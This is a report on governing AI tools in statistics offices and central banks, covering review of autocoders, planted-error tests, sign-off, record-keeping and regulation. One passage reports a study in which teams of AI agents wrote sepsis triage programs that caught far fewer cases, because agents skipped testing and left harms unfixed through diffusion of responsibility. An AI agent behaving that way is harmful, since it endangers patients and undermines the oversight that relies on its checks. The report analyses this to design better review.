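Offices can also direct reviewers' time to the subjects on which software does worst. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 versions of language models could identify the speaker's main unmet need in 150 invented interviews with refugees. Two experienced coders had independently done the same task, and a senior researcher had settled their few disagreements.

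Thirty-two of the models agreed with the human answers closely enough to meet a common standard for reliable coding. But of the 14 models that the researchers examined in detail, 13 had particular trouble with physical safety, 11 with income and 10 with water and sanitation. When people described discrimination at a clinic, some models also coded them as needing medical care. An aid agency that relied on those codes might send more medicine to a clinic that was turning people away.

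Marston and colleagues recommend spot checks for food and medical needs, and systematic human review for safety, discrimination, income, and water and sanitation. A statistics office could likewise use systematic review for occupations that its autocoder often confuses or that matter most to users.

This approach has a gap because the office knows only the code that the software assigned. If the model codes a safety problem as a need for food, the interview gets only light checks. Spot checks in the "easy" categories therefore have to be large enough to find such cases. Marston and colleagues did not test whether their scheme catches more errors than ordinary review. They also work partly for KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding. Real interviews may be harder to code than invented ones.

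### AI systems as second reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 900,000 records that staff never see. Suppose it flagged 30% of the 12,000 errors among them and 1% of the correct codes. Staff would get 12,480 more records to check, of which 3,600 would be wrong and the rest false alarms. If they caught 80% of the wrong ones, the final error rate would fall from 1.56% to 1.27%, close to what perfect human reviewers achieve without the extra check. But the AI reviewer could flag far fewer than 30% of the errors if it misread the same job titles as the autocoder.

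Teams of AI agents bring a further problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

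Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model did not guarantee a safer team.

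Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix any harm they found. The single agent's average advantage across the models was 24 points, but it fell to four once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news task less well.

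Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system did not make review reliable either. The best remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, a single agent that was responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it.

The tasks involved a conflict between two goals, which is not the usual difficulty in coding a job title. The parallel is closer for a chain of agents that flags odd values, fills gaps and checks the estimates, because every agent could do its own step properly and the unemployment rate could still be wrong. On this evidence, an office should assign one agent to test the final figure against known totals, and should not count approvals from agents that each saw only one step as independent checks.

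### What an office should measure

Many offices could easily report how often reviewers change a code, but that rate is hard to interpret. In the example, good reviewers change 14.4% of the codes they see and deferential reviewers change 7.2%. Excellent reviewers could equally have a rate of 7.2% if few of the codes they saw were wrong.

An office can test how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue. Past autocoder mistakes work best, since random wrong codes would be too easy to spot. With 500 planted errors, an office could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Planted errors should make up only a small part of the queue, because people look harder when errors are common. The office must remove the planted errors before compiling any figures.

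The same test should include codes that experts have confirmed as correct, to show how often reviewers replace them with wrong ones. To measure anchoring, the office can hide the software's suggestion for a random part of the queue and compare the codes clerks assign with and without it. If clerks assign an occupation much more often when they see suggestions, the software is influencing the published total. Comparing both sets of codes with a gold standard can show whether that influence makes the total more accurate.

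None of this covers the records that skip review, so experts need to code a random sample of those without seeing the autocoder's answers. In the example, a sample of 5,000 would put the number of hidden errors between roughly 9,000 and 15,000. The office should also occasionally test clerks without showing them suggestions to see whether their skills are fading.

A central bank can adapt the method to briefings by removing an important risk from a practice summary and checking whether reviewers with access to the source documents notice. Reviewers should work at their normal pace during these tests. A clerk whose manager counts only finished records per hour has a good reason to accept the system's suggestions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system does not harm their careers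 when managers track throughput.

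## How review, sign-off and record-keeping are organised

If a test shows that clerks miss a third of planted errors, somebody has to decide whether the next release can go ahead. Institutions try to settle in advance who approves an AI system, who monitors it, who can stop a publication and who keeps the evidence. Most start from arrangements they already use for other risks.

### The three lines model

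The three lines model divides duties among those who do the work, those who oversee its risks, and independent internal auditors. In January 2025, the BIS group that listed eight types of AI risk also recommended that central banks adapt this model to AI instead of inventing a new one.

In a statistics office that uses an autocoder, the survey team is the first line. It chooses the task, tests the software, watches for drift and is responsible for the risk of a wrong figure. Risk or quality staff outside the team form the second line. They write the rules and challenge the team's assessment of its own project. Internal auditors form the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

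The separation matters because the survey team has reasons to want the autocoder to succeed, such as a promised saving in clerical hours. But the reviewers also need to understand the autocoder, and in a small office the only people who do may be those who built it. A second line without their expertise can confirm that a test took place but not that the test was good. The vendor of a language model is outside all three lines, so the office can control it only through the contract and its own tests.

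The BIS group suggests that auditors examine the security, fairness, transparency and ethics of AI models. A statistics office should also have them check accuracy, because a secure and well-documented autocoder can still overstate the number of people in an occupation.

### Ten actions for central banks

The group also proposed ten actions for governing AI, which fall under four purposes.

| Purpose | Actions |
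|---|---|
| Set the direction | Create an AI committee with members from different fields; define principles for responsible use; establish a framework and update existing guidance |
| Know what is in use | Keep an inventory of AI tools; map the processes and people that each tool affects |
| Control the risks | Assess risks and controls; monitor systems regularly; report anomalies and incidents |
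| Keep up with change | Train staff; review the framework |

The inventory supports most of the other actions, because an institution cannot monitor AI tools it does not know about. The BIS group suggests analysing network traffic to find AI tools that staff use without telling the IT department. It also proposes that the second line monitor systems for drift and poor performance and report to the AI committee. Incident reports would go to the same committee, so it can see which controls failed.

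The group treats AI output as a draft that a human expert must review. This requirement is separate from the ten actions, none of which specifies who approves a particular figure or briefing. The group's examples of practices to prohibit include publishing AI-written documents without proper review "due to urgency". Statistics offices need that rule more than most organisations, because they announce release times in advance and any delay is public.

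### Three institutions compared

The Reserve Bank of Australia, the Bank of England and the Australian Bureau of Statistics have each published an outline of their arrangements.

| | RBA | Bank of England | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior roles | Head of Knowledge Management is the accountable official | Chief Data Officer and Chief Information Officer chair the AI committee | An accountable official and a Chief AI Officer |
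| Review of proposals | An advisory and assurance group, under an AI Committee | Self-assessment by staff, with a guide to when they should escalate | Internal governance forums |
| Limits on staff | Approved tools only | Approved tools for set uses; some tools and activities prohibited | Compulsory training and acceptable-use rules |
| Records | Register of AI applications built in-house | Central repository of AI projects, planned in 2025 | Version and release date of each occupation-coding model |
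| Problems in use | General incident process | Committee provides a way for staff to flag risks | Performance metrics, investigation of reported anomalies, periodic reviews |

The RBA's *AI Transparency Statement* commits the bank to vetting outside vendors and having staff review AI output before they rely on it. The bank's accountable official answers for its AI policy, but if a wage forecast were wrong, the economists who produced it would be better placed to explain it because they know far more about it. An institution therefore needs to name someone responsible for each important output, as well as someone responsible for the policy.

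The Bank of England leaves more to individual teams. Benford said its policy should let them make their own decisions about AI tools, without sending every question to a central bottleneck. A committee on AI and data ethics meets monthly, and staff test riskier uses, such as those involving sensitive data, against an ethics framework. Letting teams decide saves time, but a team that assesses its own proposal has a motive to rate the risk as low, so someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the assessments.

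Under the Bank's TRUSTED principles, AI systems should be targeted, reliable, understood, secure, tested, ethical and durable. Benford (2024), in *TRUSTED AI*, said that the Bank might in time need controlled experiments on how people and AI tools make decisions together, including under stress. These would test more than the software, and the evidence on reviewers who defer to suggestions is a good reason to run them.

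Benford said that the Bank did not use AI to make decisions. Three months later, *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (2025) included plans for some "decision automation" for specific tasks, defined as automating decisions without any human involvement. The two positions are compatible if the automated decisions are minor, such as where to send an email, but staff need a written list of which decisions can be automated.

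The Bank has also used AI to modernise the code behind its 35,000 published statistics. Benford said that AI wrote and tested the new code, which cut several months of work to days. Tests that a model writes for its own code can repeat the code's mistakes, so the Bank could check the code better by running the old and new programs on the same data and investigating every series that differs.

The ABS relies partly on users to report anomalies, according to its *AI transparency statement* (2026). Users are good at noticing strange results, such as those the bureau's autocoder produces because it assumes that every entry describes a job. It codes "prisoner" as a correctional officer and "student" as a student services adviser, according to the *WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide* (2025). Users are unlikely to notice when an occupation's share falls by a tenth of a percentage point each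 year, so the bureau has to use its performance metrics to detect slow drift.

The ABS also tells the public that, apart from a Census chatbot, they "will not be impacted by our use of AI". That is reasonable if it means no one loses a benefit because of how their answer was coded. But the bureau planned to use its autocoder for the 2026 Census, and a systematic error there could affect decisions about training places or local services.

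### What the Reserve Bank's framework leaves out

The RBA's AI framework excludes rule-based models, one-off analysis, and statistical and economic models that follow a fixed specification and do not update themselves. The exclusions make sense because a register of every regression would be too long to use. Still, it can be unclear whether the framework covers some important work.

Suppose a new tariff takes effect a week before a rate decision. An economist uses an approved AI assistant to write a program that estimates the effect on prices, and the resulting chart goes into a paper for the board. The analysis is a one-off, so it falls outside the framework, and the register does not list it because nobody built an application. The RBA still expects staff to disclose AI's influence and keep documentation, but the assurance group would have no reason to look at the program. Such work is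 most common after a shock, when mistakes do the most harm.

A fixed economic model can also contain AI-written code. If an AI assistant translates the model into a new programming language and gets one equation wrong, the error ends up in a model that the framework does not treat as AI. An exploratory model can gradually become permanent if staff reuse it every quarter and nobody registers it.

The Bank of England's AI strategy likewise leaves out traditional econometric models, but Benford described separate policies on model risk that cover the hundreds of models in regular use. The gap is smaller where such policies exist, but they need to include a check on whether AI wrote any of the code. A simpler rule for any institution would be to require a record for anything that supports a published figure or a policy decision, whatever technology produced it.

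### From proposal to approval

A statistics office might want a language model to code 50,000 job descriptions a month so that it can publish employment by occupation. The ONS's plans for Survey Assist show how some of the steps work in practice.

The survey team first proposes the use and gives it a risk tier. The BIS group would classify projects by how sensitive the model's inputs and outputs are. That protects confidentiality, but a nowcast that used only public data would get a low rating even if an error could mislead a rate-setting committee. The office therefore also needs to rate the harm a wrong figure could cause. An internal search tool might belong in the lowest tier and anything that changes the headline unemployment rate in the highest. Occupation coding belongs in the middle, so it needs an independent test and monthly monitoring but not the personal approval of the head of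 the office.

Before the test, as in Tam's checklist, the team agrees a pass mark with a statistician who did not help build the system. They might require that no more than 3% of final codes are wrong and that no broad occupation's share of employment is off by more than half a percentage point. The autocoder in the earlier example, with 2.8% of records wrong, would meet the first condition but fail the second, because it overstated one occupation's share by 0.8 points. The team also sets the confidence threshold and tests the whole process, including the clerks' part in it.

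One named person then approves the system. The senior responsible owner entry in the ONS record for Survey Assist mentions both the surveys directorate, which knows the survey, and digital services, which runs the software. But if the vendor withdraws the model a week before a release, one person must be able to decide what to do.

Each month's figures need their own sign-off, separate from approval of the system. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, updated its procedure for official statistics in May 2026. Under this procedure, staff agree a list of checks in advance and log who carried out each one. They also log any checks that nobody did, so that the person signing can judge whether the rest are enough. The responsible analyst signs a statement summarising the checks and any weaknesses in the figures, and a senior statistician considers it before giving final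 approval.

### How many records to check

To find out whether the error rate is within 3%, the office needs experts to code a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample size for a 95% margin of error is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²,

where p is the expected error rate. For an error rate of 3% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005², or about 4,500 records. The size of the survey matters little unless the sample is a large part of it. For a survey of 50,000 records, about 4,100 would be enough.

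A much smaller check leaves the error rate uncertain, even if it finds no errors. Suppose experts code 300 records and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The office can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean hundreds of errors in 50,000 records. If the experts found nine errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%.

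Even a sample of 4,500 records gives only a rough error rate for a rare occupation. An occupation that accounts for 1% of jobs would have about 45 records in the sample, and if 10% of those were wrong, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The office should sample more heavily from small occupations that matter to users, and then weight the results so that the overall error rate stays correct. It should also draw separate samples of the records that clerks have reviewed and those that the model coded alone.

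After approval, the office could spread the work over the year by checking 375 records a month. At a 3% error rate, it would expect to find about 11 errors each month. It could investigate whenever it found 20 or more, which would happen by chance in about 1% of months. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the office would have about a three-in-four chance of reaching that threshold in any one month. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, but the office could combine several months of results to look for them.

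### Release day

Before each release, staff in the example would check that:

- the model version, prompt and confidence threshold are the ones that the office approved;
- the shares of records that the model declined to code or sent to clerks are close to normal;
- the model still gets its usual score on a fixed set of gold-standard cases;
- the month's fresh sample has fewer than 20 errors;
- other evidence, such as payroll data, supports any large change in an occupation.

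The ONS plans to rerun Survey Assist's fixed set when Google updates the underlying language model. Everything else stays the same, so the rerun can reveal a change in the model. The fresh sample is needed to detect changes in how people describe their jobs, because the fixed set contains no new job titles. Before publishing, the ONS also investigates occupations and industries that seem over- or under-represented.

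Somebody must have the authority to stop the release without the approval of the team that wants to publish. It helps to write down the grounds for doing so beforehand, because people may suspect political interference if an office delays an unwelcome jobs figure for reasons it gives only on the day. A rule that requires a delay after 20 errors in the sample is easier to defend.

An office can stop only part of a release. For example, occupation codes do not affect the headline unemployment rate, so the office could publish the rate on time and hold back only the occupation tables.

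It also needs a fallback. Coding all 50,000 records by hand at a minute each would take about 830 hours, or a week's work for 22 clerks whom the office may no longer employ. The office could more realistically go back to the previous autocoder or publish only broad occupations. The ABS's batch service already does something similar for individual records, assigning a broader category when it cannot support a detailed one. A second language model from the same vendor would be a poor fallback if the vendor's whole service failed. APRA, Australia's financial regulator, found that some of the firms it oversees depend heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. The office should rehearse its fallback at least once on real data, because an old program may no longer run.

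### Correcting a published error

The ONS had to correct its occupation data after an error that was not caused by AI. On 18 July 2022 it announced that switching from its 2010 occupation classification to the 2020 version had caused miscoding in several surveys. It urged caution with detailed occupations and data derived from them, and listed what was still reliable, including the 2021 Census and headline figures that did not come directly from occupation data.

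That is a good model for a correction notice, because it let users decide whether their own work was affected. ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022) then found only a marginal effect on the broadest occupation groups. Fixing the detailed data took much longer. The ONS (2023) released revised Labour Force Survey data on 11 July 2023, nearly a year after the announcement, after postponing the release twice for further analysis and quality checks. The revision covered January 2021 to September 2022, so it included some data from after the announcement.

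The office in the example would follow the same steps and also tell its AI committee. DSIT's error log is a useful template for the report. It has fields for when the error occurred, when and how somebody noticed it, how serious it was, what caused it and what staff did to prevent another. Staff consult the log when planning the next edition to decide which checks to add.

The DSIT log covers only errors in published releases. An office that uses AI should also log the errors it catches before publication, because they show which checks work. For example, if the monthly sample exposed a faulty model update, managers would have a reason to keep paying for the sample.

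### What someone else needs to rerun the work

When users question a figure a year later, the people who produced it may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model, so the record has to be complete enough for someone who was not involved to repeat the work.

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the data, including people's original answers | Later edits to the survey file would change the result |
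| Prompts and settings, including temperature and confidence threshold | Small changes in wording can move many records |
| Exact versions of the model and software packages | A newer version may give different codes |
| The program code that ran | Staff may have changed the program since |
| The model's output for each record | Nobody may be able to run the model again |
| Each override, with the old code, the new code, the person and the reason | It separates the software's mistakes from those of staff |
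| Test results, pass marks and approvals, with dates | It shows that nobody chose the standard afterwards |

With the ABS's autocoder, one of these items, the model's version, can easily go missing. Users can choose a particular model or request the latest one, so the same request could use different models in different years. The response for a single record contains a code, a label and a confidence score, but not the model's version. The ABS also deletes users' data after processing to protect privacy, so an agency that uses the service has to record the version and keep the responses itself.

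Storing the output is especially valuable for language models, because rerunning the same model on the same data may not give the same codes. With the stored output, an auditor can rebuild the published table exactly, then rerun the model to see how much the codes vary. ClassifAI produces much of what this record needs. According to the ONS Data Science Campus, it gives the chosen code, the other candidates with their estimated likelihoods, and a written explanation. The candidates are better evidence than the explanation, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

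Keeping these records partly conflicts with confidentiality, since job descriptions can identify people. The ONS intends to keep the data it uses to evaluate Survey Assist only as long as it needs them to validate the tool. If it deleted them while people were still using the published figures, nobody could repeat the test that justified the approval. A restricted archive with a fixed deletion date would protect respondents and leave time for questions.

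### A briefing with no answer key

The reviewer of an AI-assisted policy briefing has to trace each claim to its source, because there is no single correct summary of the economy to compare the briefing with. This differs from reviewing occupation codes, where experts can agree on the right code for most jobs.

Suppose an economist uses a language model to condense a large set of reports into a briefing for a rate-setting committee. The economist keeps a copy of the reports and has the model link each factual claim to the passage that supports it. A second economist then reads each passage and marks the claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported. This check is needed because a link to a real report does not prove that the report supports the claim. Benford said that the Bank of England was building checks that refer generated text back to source documents. The Bank's trials of AI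 assistants also found limits in how reliably they could summarise very large numbers of documents.

If the briefing makes 80 factual claims and each takes three minutes to trace, the review takes four hours. A reviewer who is short of time might check a random 30, but would then miss a single wrong claim five times out of eight. An invented figure could change how a committee member votes, so the reviewer should trace every number and every claim that supports the main conclusion, and use sampling only for the background.

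Tracing cannot reveal omissions, so the second economist can list the most important risks in the source reports before reading the draft, and then check which ones are missing from it. Some sentences, such as "The risks to inflation are balanced", are judgements with no source to trace, so a named economist has to adopt them and be ready to defend them.

The record should contain the source reports, the prompts, the model's first draft, the reviewer's marks and the final version. Comparing the first draft with the final version shows what people changed. If they changed almost nothing in dozens of briefings, either the model is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking its drafts.

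### What it costs, and when forms replace scrutiny

Checking an autocoder takes little time compared with the clerical work it saves in a large survey. The US Census Bureau's new autocoder sends about 500,000 fewer cases a year to clerks, which would save about 8,300 hours at a minute per case. At the same speed, two experts could each code a sample of 4,500 records in a combined 150 hours, less than 2% of the time saved. They would also have to settle their disagreements. There would be about 220 of these if the experts agreed as often as the office coders in the earlier study of occupation look-up tools, and about 1,330 if they agreed only as often as the regional experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

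Checking is harder to justify for small surveys. In a survey of 5,000 records, the office would have to check about 2,400 to get the same precision, and might do better to leave the coding to clerks. It could also accept a wider margin of error, or share a test with other offices that use the same classification and language. A committee that meets monthly can approve new tools but is too slow to deal with a fault on the morning of a release, so the survey team needs its own authority to act.

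More paperwork can be added without making review more careful. In its record for Survey Assist, the ONS answered "No" to external supplier involvement, but a later entry lists Google as the external vendor of the language model. The first answer may still be correct, since the question may refer only to suppliers who build the tool. But someone who read only that answer would miss the survey's dependence on Google's model, which is the dependence most likely to disrupt it.

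Managers can look for signs that staff are completing forms without properly reviewing the work. An approver who has never refused or delayed anything may have received only sound work, or may be signing it off without checking. If every self-assessment gives a low risk rating, the questions are probably too easy. DSIT's practice of recording skipped checks helps because it lets staff admit that they ran out of time instead of ticking a box for a check they didn't do.

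Internal auditors can test review, sign-off and record-keeping together by picking several published tables or briefings at random, asking what AI was used in each and looking for the matching records. Starting from the register of AI systems instead would miss anything people didn't enter. The auditors could then ask a colleague from another team to rebuild one of the tables using only those records. This would soon reveal a missing prompt or an unexplained override, even if every form had been signed.

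## Whether existing codes, laws and audits are enough

An internal auditor can check whether an office followed its own procedures, but the quality of those procedures depends on professional codes, laws and outside bodies, most of which predate language models. Statisticians disagree about whether these rules already cover AI or whether AI needs its own.

### Another method, or a new kind of system

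Dumpert makes the best case for relying on existing rules. In Germany, with very few exceptions, an office may compile an official statistic only if a law provides for it, so parliament has already debated what the office may collect. A 1983 constitutional court ruling on the census forbids combining statistics and personal data in ways that allow profiling, whatever the software. European quality rules require accurate results and published methods. Dumpert compared six risks of machine learning with these laws and quality rules and found that the rules already covered every risk except environmental harm.

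Rules about results also last longer than rules about technology. A requirement that published occupation shares be accurate applies equally whether clerks, a phrase dictionary or a language model assigned the codes. A separate rulebook for AI would have to define AI. A biased autocoder that used fixed rules might then be exempt from checks that a more accurate language model had to pass.

Supporters of separate rules for AI point to the harm it can do. In *International Framework on the Responsible AI for Official Statistics*, a group convened by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) argues that badly deployed models can violate privacy, reinforce biases and support questionable decisions. The group therefore wants a framework for how statistical offices design, develop and use models.

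A stronger argument is that existing rules require offices to explain and control their methods, which does not help much if offices can no longer do either. Staff can read every coefficient in a regression, and it stays the same until they change it. With a language model bought from a vendor, they cannot trace how it assigned a code or inspect all its training data, and the vendor may replace it.

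The two positions overlap. Dumpert's conclusion covers machine learning that works on the data, not generative AI that writes summaries and documents, and it holds only if offices strictly follow the rules. A year earlier, Saidani and Dumpert (2024) had argued in *Quality Dimensions of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* that existing quality frameworks were designed for "classical" statistical production and that machine learning needed a tailored one. German official statistics has since made quality guidelines for AI projects binding. Dumpert therefore rejects a separate ethical framework but accepts specific quality rules for AI, which is much of what the other side wants.

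### What the UK Code asks of an AI-coded table

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025) sets ten standards for official statistics, each with a list of required practices. By law, accredited statistics must continue to meet them. The standards do not mention AI, but in June 2026 the Office told producers to apply the Code to AI as they would to any other method or model.

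Here is how some of the practices would apply to a table of employment by occupation that relies on an autocoder.

| Practice | Application to the table |
|---|---|
| 2.3: the chief statistician approves methods | A senior statistician has to approve the autocoder |
| 6.9: check quality in proportion to need, and compare with other sources where possible | Staff compare occupation totals with evidence such as payroll data |
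| 6.10: measure error, including bias, where possible | The office estimates the error in each occupation's share, not only the accuracy of individual codes |
| 6.11: regularly review whether methods are still suitable | Experts code fresh samples to look for drift |
| 7.4: be clear about methods and potential bias | The release explains that software coded the answers and where it tends to go wrong |
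| 7.5: give notice of planned changes, with a consistent back series where possible | The office warns users before it changes models and recodes earlier months |
| 10.5: ensure that statistics are reproducible | The office keeps the model's output for every record |

Practice 6.10 applies to the autocoder that coded 97.2% of records correctly but overstated an occupation's share by 0.8 percentage points. The Code requires a check for that bias without having to mention AI. However, phrases such as "where possible" leave the producer a lot of discretion. An office that found hand-coding too expensive could say that measuring the bias was not possible.

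Practice 7.5 has a more specific gap because it covers only planned changes. If a vendor updates a model without notice, the office cannot warn users in advance. Practice 6.11 requires regular reviews, but if these are yearly, a false fall in employment could stay on the record for months. The regulator could close this gap with one sentence telling offices either to use a model version that the vendor cannot change or to retest the model before every release.

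The Code also has to be enforced, and the third edition is still new. In *The refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, Humpherson (2026), who heads the regulator, told senior statisticians that new and updated statistics should comply from the start, while existing ones need a plan with deadlines. Humpherson added that the regulator takes account of an organisation's size, risk and maturity. An old survey with a new autocoder could arguably fall into either group. The regulator should treat it as updated, because the change of method creates the new risk.

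The third edition requires every producer to publish a statement of compliance. In its statement, DSIT (2026) says it uses "trained large language models" to capture publicly available data, and it promises to explain the limitations of its data in each release. But readers cannot tell from the sentence about language models alone which statistics used a model or how often the model was wrong. A producer can apparently meet the requirement while disclosing very little about AI, so the useful detail has to be published with each statistic.

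### Guidance for models, and the update

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance for Models* gives more detailed advice. It recommends an accountable officer who knows the model's methods, limitations and risks, and a chain of responsibility that shows whom to contact when something goes wrong. If an outside partner builds the model, the statistical office should settle that chain before agreeing to the work. Its own team must then question the methods until it fully understands them, and it needs the skills to maintain the model after the partner leaves.

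In the guidance's example, one team builds a model for another. The developers report their design choices to the users, train them and stay in touch afterwards. That is sensible advice for two teams in the same organisation. But an office that rents a language model from Google is unlikely to get regular meetings with the people who built it, and even they could not fully explain why the model coded a particular "engineer" as a boiler repairer.

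The guidance allows opaque models. It distinguishes explainability, the ability to follow a model through every stage, from interpretability, assurance that the model does what its users think it does. An office may use a model it cannot fully explain if it tests the model rigorously, tells users about the limitation and is sure that a simpler model would not be adequate. To test a model that codes job descriptions, for example, it might change one word of a description at a time and check that the codes change sensibly. This is close to Tam's view that tests can provide assurance when nobody can follow how the software reaches its results.

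The guidance covers machine learning but states that it is not a regulatory document for AI. In June 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation said that it was updating the guidance to apply clearly to AI tools and the revised Code, including on human oversight and accountability for outputs. In July 2026 its website still had the version of 3 August 2022. That version predates ChatGPT, and an office that follows it has to work out for itself what to do about prompts, vendor updates and answers that vary between runs.

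Government statisticians are also trying to fill the gaps. Lester's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics* describes a steering group set up at the start of 2026 to find out how offices use AI and what guidance they lack. A second group is collecting case studies, including failures. The regulator's claim that the Code covers AI is reasonable, but all this work suggests that many statisticians do not yet know how to apply the Code to AI.

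### The two UNECE frameworks

The Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms gives statistical offices five dimensions for comparing methods. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) explain that it supplements older quality frameworks because those tend to judge the final statistic, whereas machine learning often produces an intermediate output, such as an occupation code.

UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022) defines the dimensions as follows:

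- **Accuracy:** how close the result is to the true value.
- **Explainability:** how well a person can understand the way a prediction follows from the inputs.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the same data and algorithm give the same result, and whether other suitable methods support it.
- **Timeliness:** how long it takes to develop the method and to produce results with it.
- **Cost effectiveness:** how accurate the method is for its cost.

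UNECE's definition of accuracy includes both the share of records that a model codes correctly and the accuracy of the final estimate, so it would cover the error in the occupation's share. UNECE also wants offices to keep monitoring accuracy, because a test score is valid only for new data that resemble the test data.

To check reproducibility, UNECE proposes that someone independent of the original researcher repeat the analysis inside the office, which avoids releasing confidential records. The office should also try a few other suitable algorithms. If a second autocoder put an occupation's share at 10% instead of 10.8%, staff would have to explain the difference. Agreement would be less informative, because both autocoders could make the same error. UNECE acknowledges that reproducibility shows whether methods give essentially the same result, not whether the result is good.

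When judging cost effectiveness, an office should first set the minimum accuracy and then compare costs only among the methods that reach it. Suppose one autocoder scores 0.80 for accuracy and costs £100,000, while another scores 0.90 and costs £200,000. The first gives more accuracy per pound, but it is not accurate enough if users need at least 0.85.

The word "explainable" can also cause confusion. In UNECE's example, a model codes an injured worker who was "chopping something on a wood board" as a cook. Changing "chopping" to "carving" changes the code to sculptor. This test helps to explain the prediction in UNECE's sense. Under the UK guidance, it would count towards interpretability instead, because nobody has followed the model through every stage. An office that calls its autocoder explainable therefore needs to say which definition it is using.

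The five dimensions do not include fairness. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) shows how each dimension relates to fairness. For example, an autocoder could be accurate overall but wrong much more often about jobs that migrants tend to do. Germany's version of the framework adds robustness as a sixth dimension, which is useful when survey answers change or a vendor updates a model.

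UNECE's separate framework on responsible AI is broader. The Living Library's *Responsible AI for Official Statistics Framework* quotes a summary that names fairness, accountability, transparency and validity among its principles. Sarakinos (2024), in *Navigating Responsible AI*, presents six similar principles from Statistics Canada and links them to the UN's principles for official statistics:

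- AI should have an ethical purpose, benefit the public and limit environmental harm;
- people should be responsible for it and answer for what it does;
- outsiders should be able to see how offices use it and understand its results;
- it should treat people fairly and not exclude or discriminate against anyone;
- it should keep data private and secure;
- its results should be valid and hold up when conditions change.

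Much of this repeats existing duties, as Dumpert would point out. The clearest addition is environmental sustainability, the one gap that Dumpert found.

A separate framework may be useful more for the work it prompts than for its principles. Statistics Canada, for example, planned an Office of Responsible AI that would review systems, including generative AI, and keep a register of them. But new rules can also match scrutiny poorly to risk. Statistics Canada's draft scheme would give full scrutiny to models that impute missing data but only light "responsible AI" checks to automated classification, which it groups with tools for office efficiency. If automated classification includes coding survey answers, software that changes a published table could get less scrutiny because of its category.

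### European law

The EU's regulation on European statistics makes the head of each national statistics office solely responsible for deciding statistical methods, standards and procedures. This gives legal force to the UN principle that professionals choose the methods. But if a vendor changes a model without telling the office, figures published using that model come from a method the head never approved. The head needs a contract that prevents this, because someone with legal authority over methods may still not know when one has changed.

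EU institutions must also give reasons for their legal acts and for decisions that affect people. This duty has little bearing on an unemployment rate, because the figure doesn't grant or refuse anyone anything, but it does apply to the ECB. In its 2018 Weiss judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the ECB had adequately explained its bond purchases, partly through press releases, press conferences and published accounts of its meetings. The reasons don't have to cover every relevant fact, so the ECB could probably give a lawful explanation of a rate decision without describing the machine-learning model behind one of its forecasts.

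The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits, but not systems that compile statistics or set interest rates, so an autocoder normally falls outside these duties. Under the Act, most of the duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

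Two lighter parts of the Act are more relevant. Since August 2025, one has required companies that place new general-purpose models on the EU market to tell developers who build on them what the models can and cannot do. A statistics office that builds an autocoder on such a model could use this information in its own assessment. General quality rules for statistics could not impose that duty on a vendor, which is good evidence that existing rules needed adding to. The duty does not give the office a right to keep using an old version of the model.

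The Act also requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, which could include commentary on monthly jobs figures. But the duty does not apply if people have reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as would usually be the case at a statistics office. The exemption does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors. If the reviewing economist misses an invented explanation for a fall in employment, the office could still publish it without telling readers that AI wrote it.

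Data protection law covers how offices handle survey answers but not whether the resulting totals are right. Dumpert notes that the right not to be subject to automated decisions can in principle apply to official statistics. The UK, no longer bound by EU law, is preparing more specific rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* (2026) reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the UK's data protection regulator to write a code on personal data in AI systems.

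### US federal rules

US law has long required federal statistical agencies to keep the answers they collect for statistical purposes confidential. In October 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a regulation requiring these agencies to produce relevant and timely information, make it credible and accurate, remain objective, and protect the trust of the people who supply data. Like the UK Code, these duties apply whether a clerk or a language model classifies an answer.

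The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) cites research that compared guidelines for official statistics and found that they agreed most on credibility, transparency and trust, and somewhat less on accountability.

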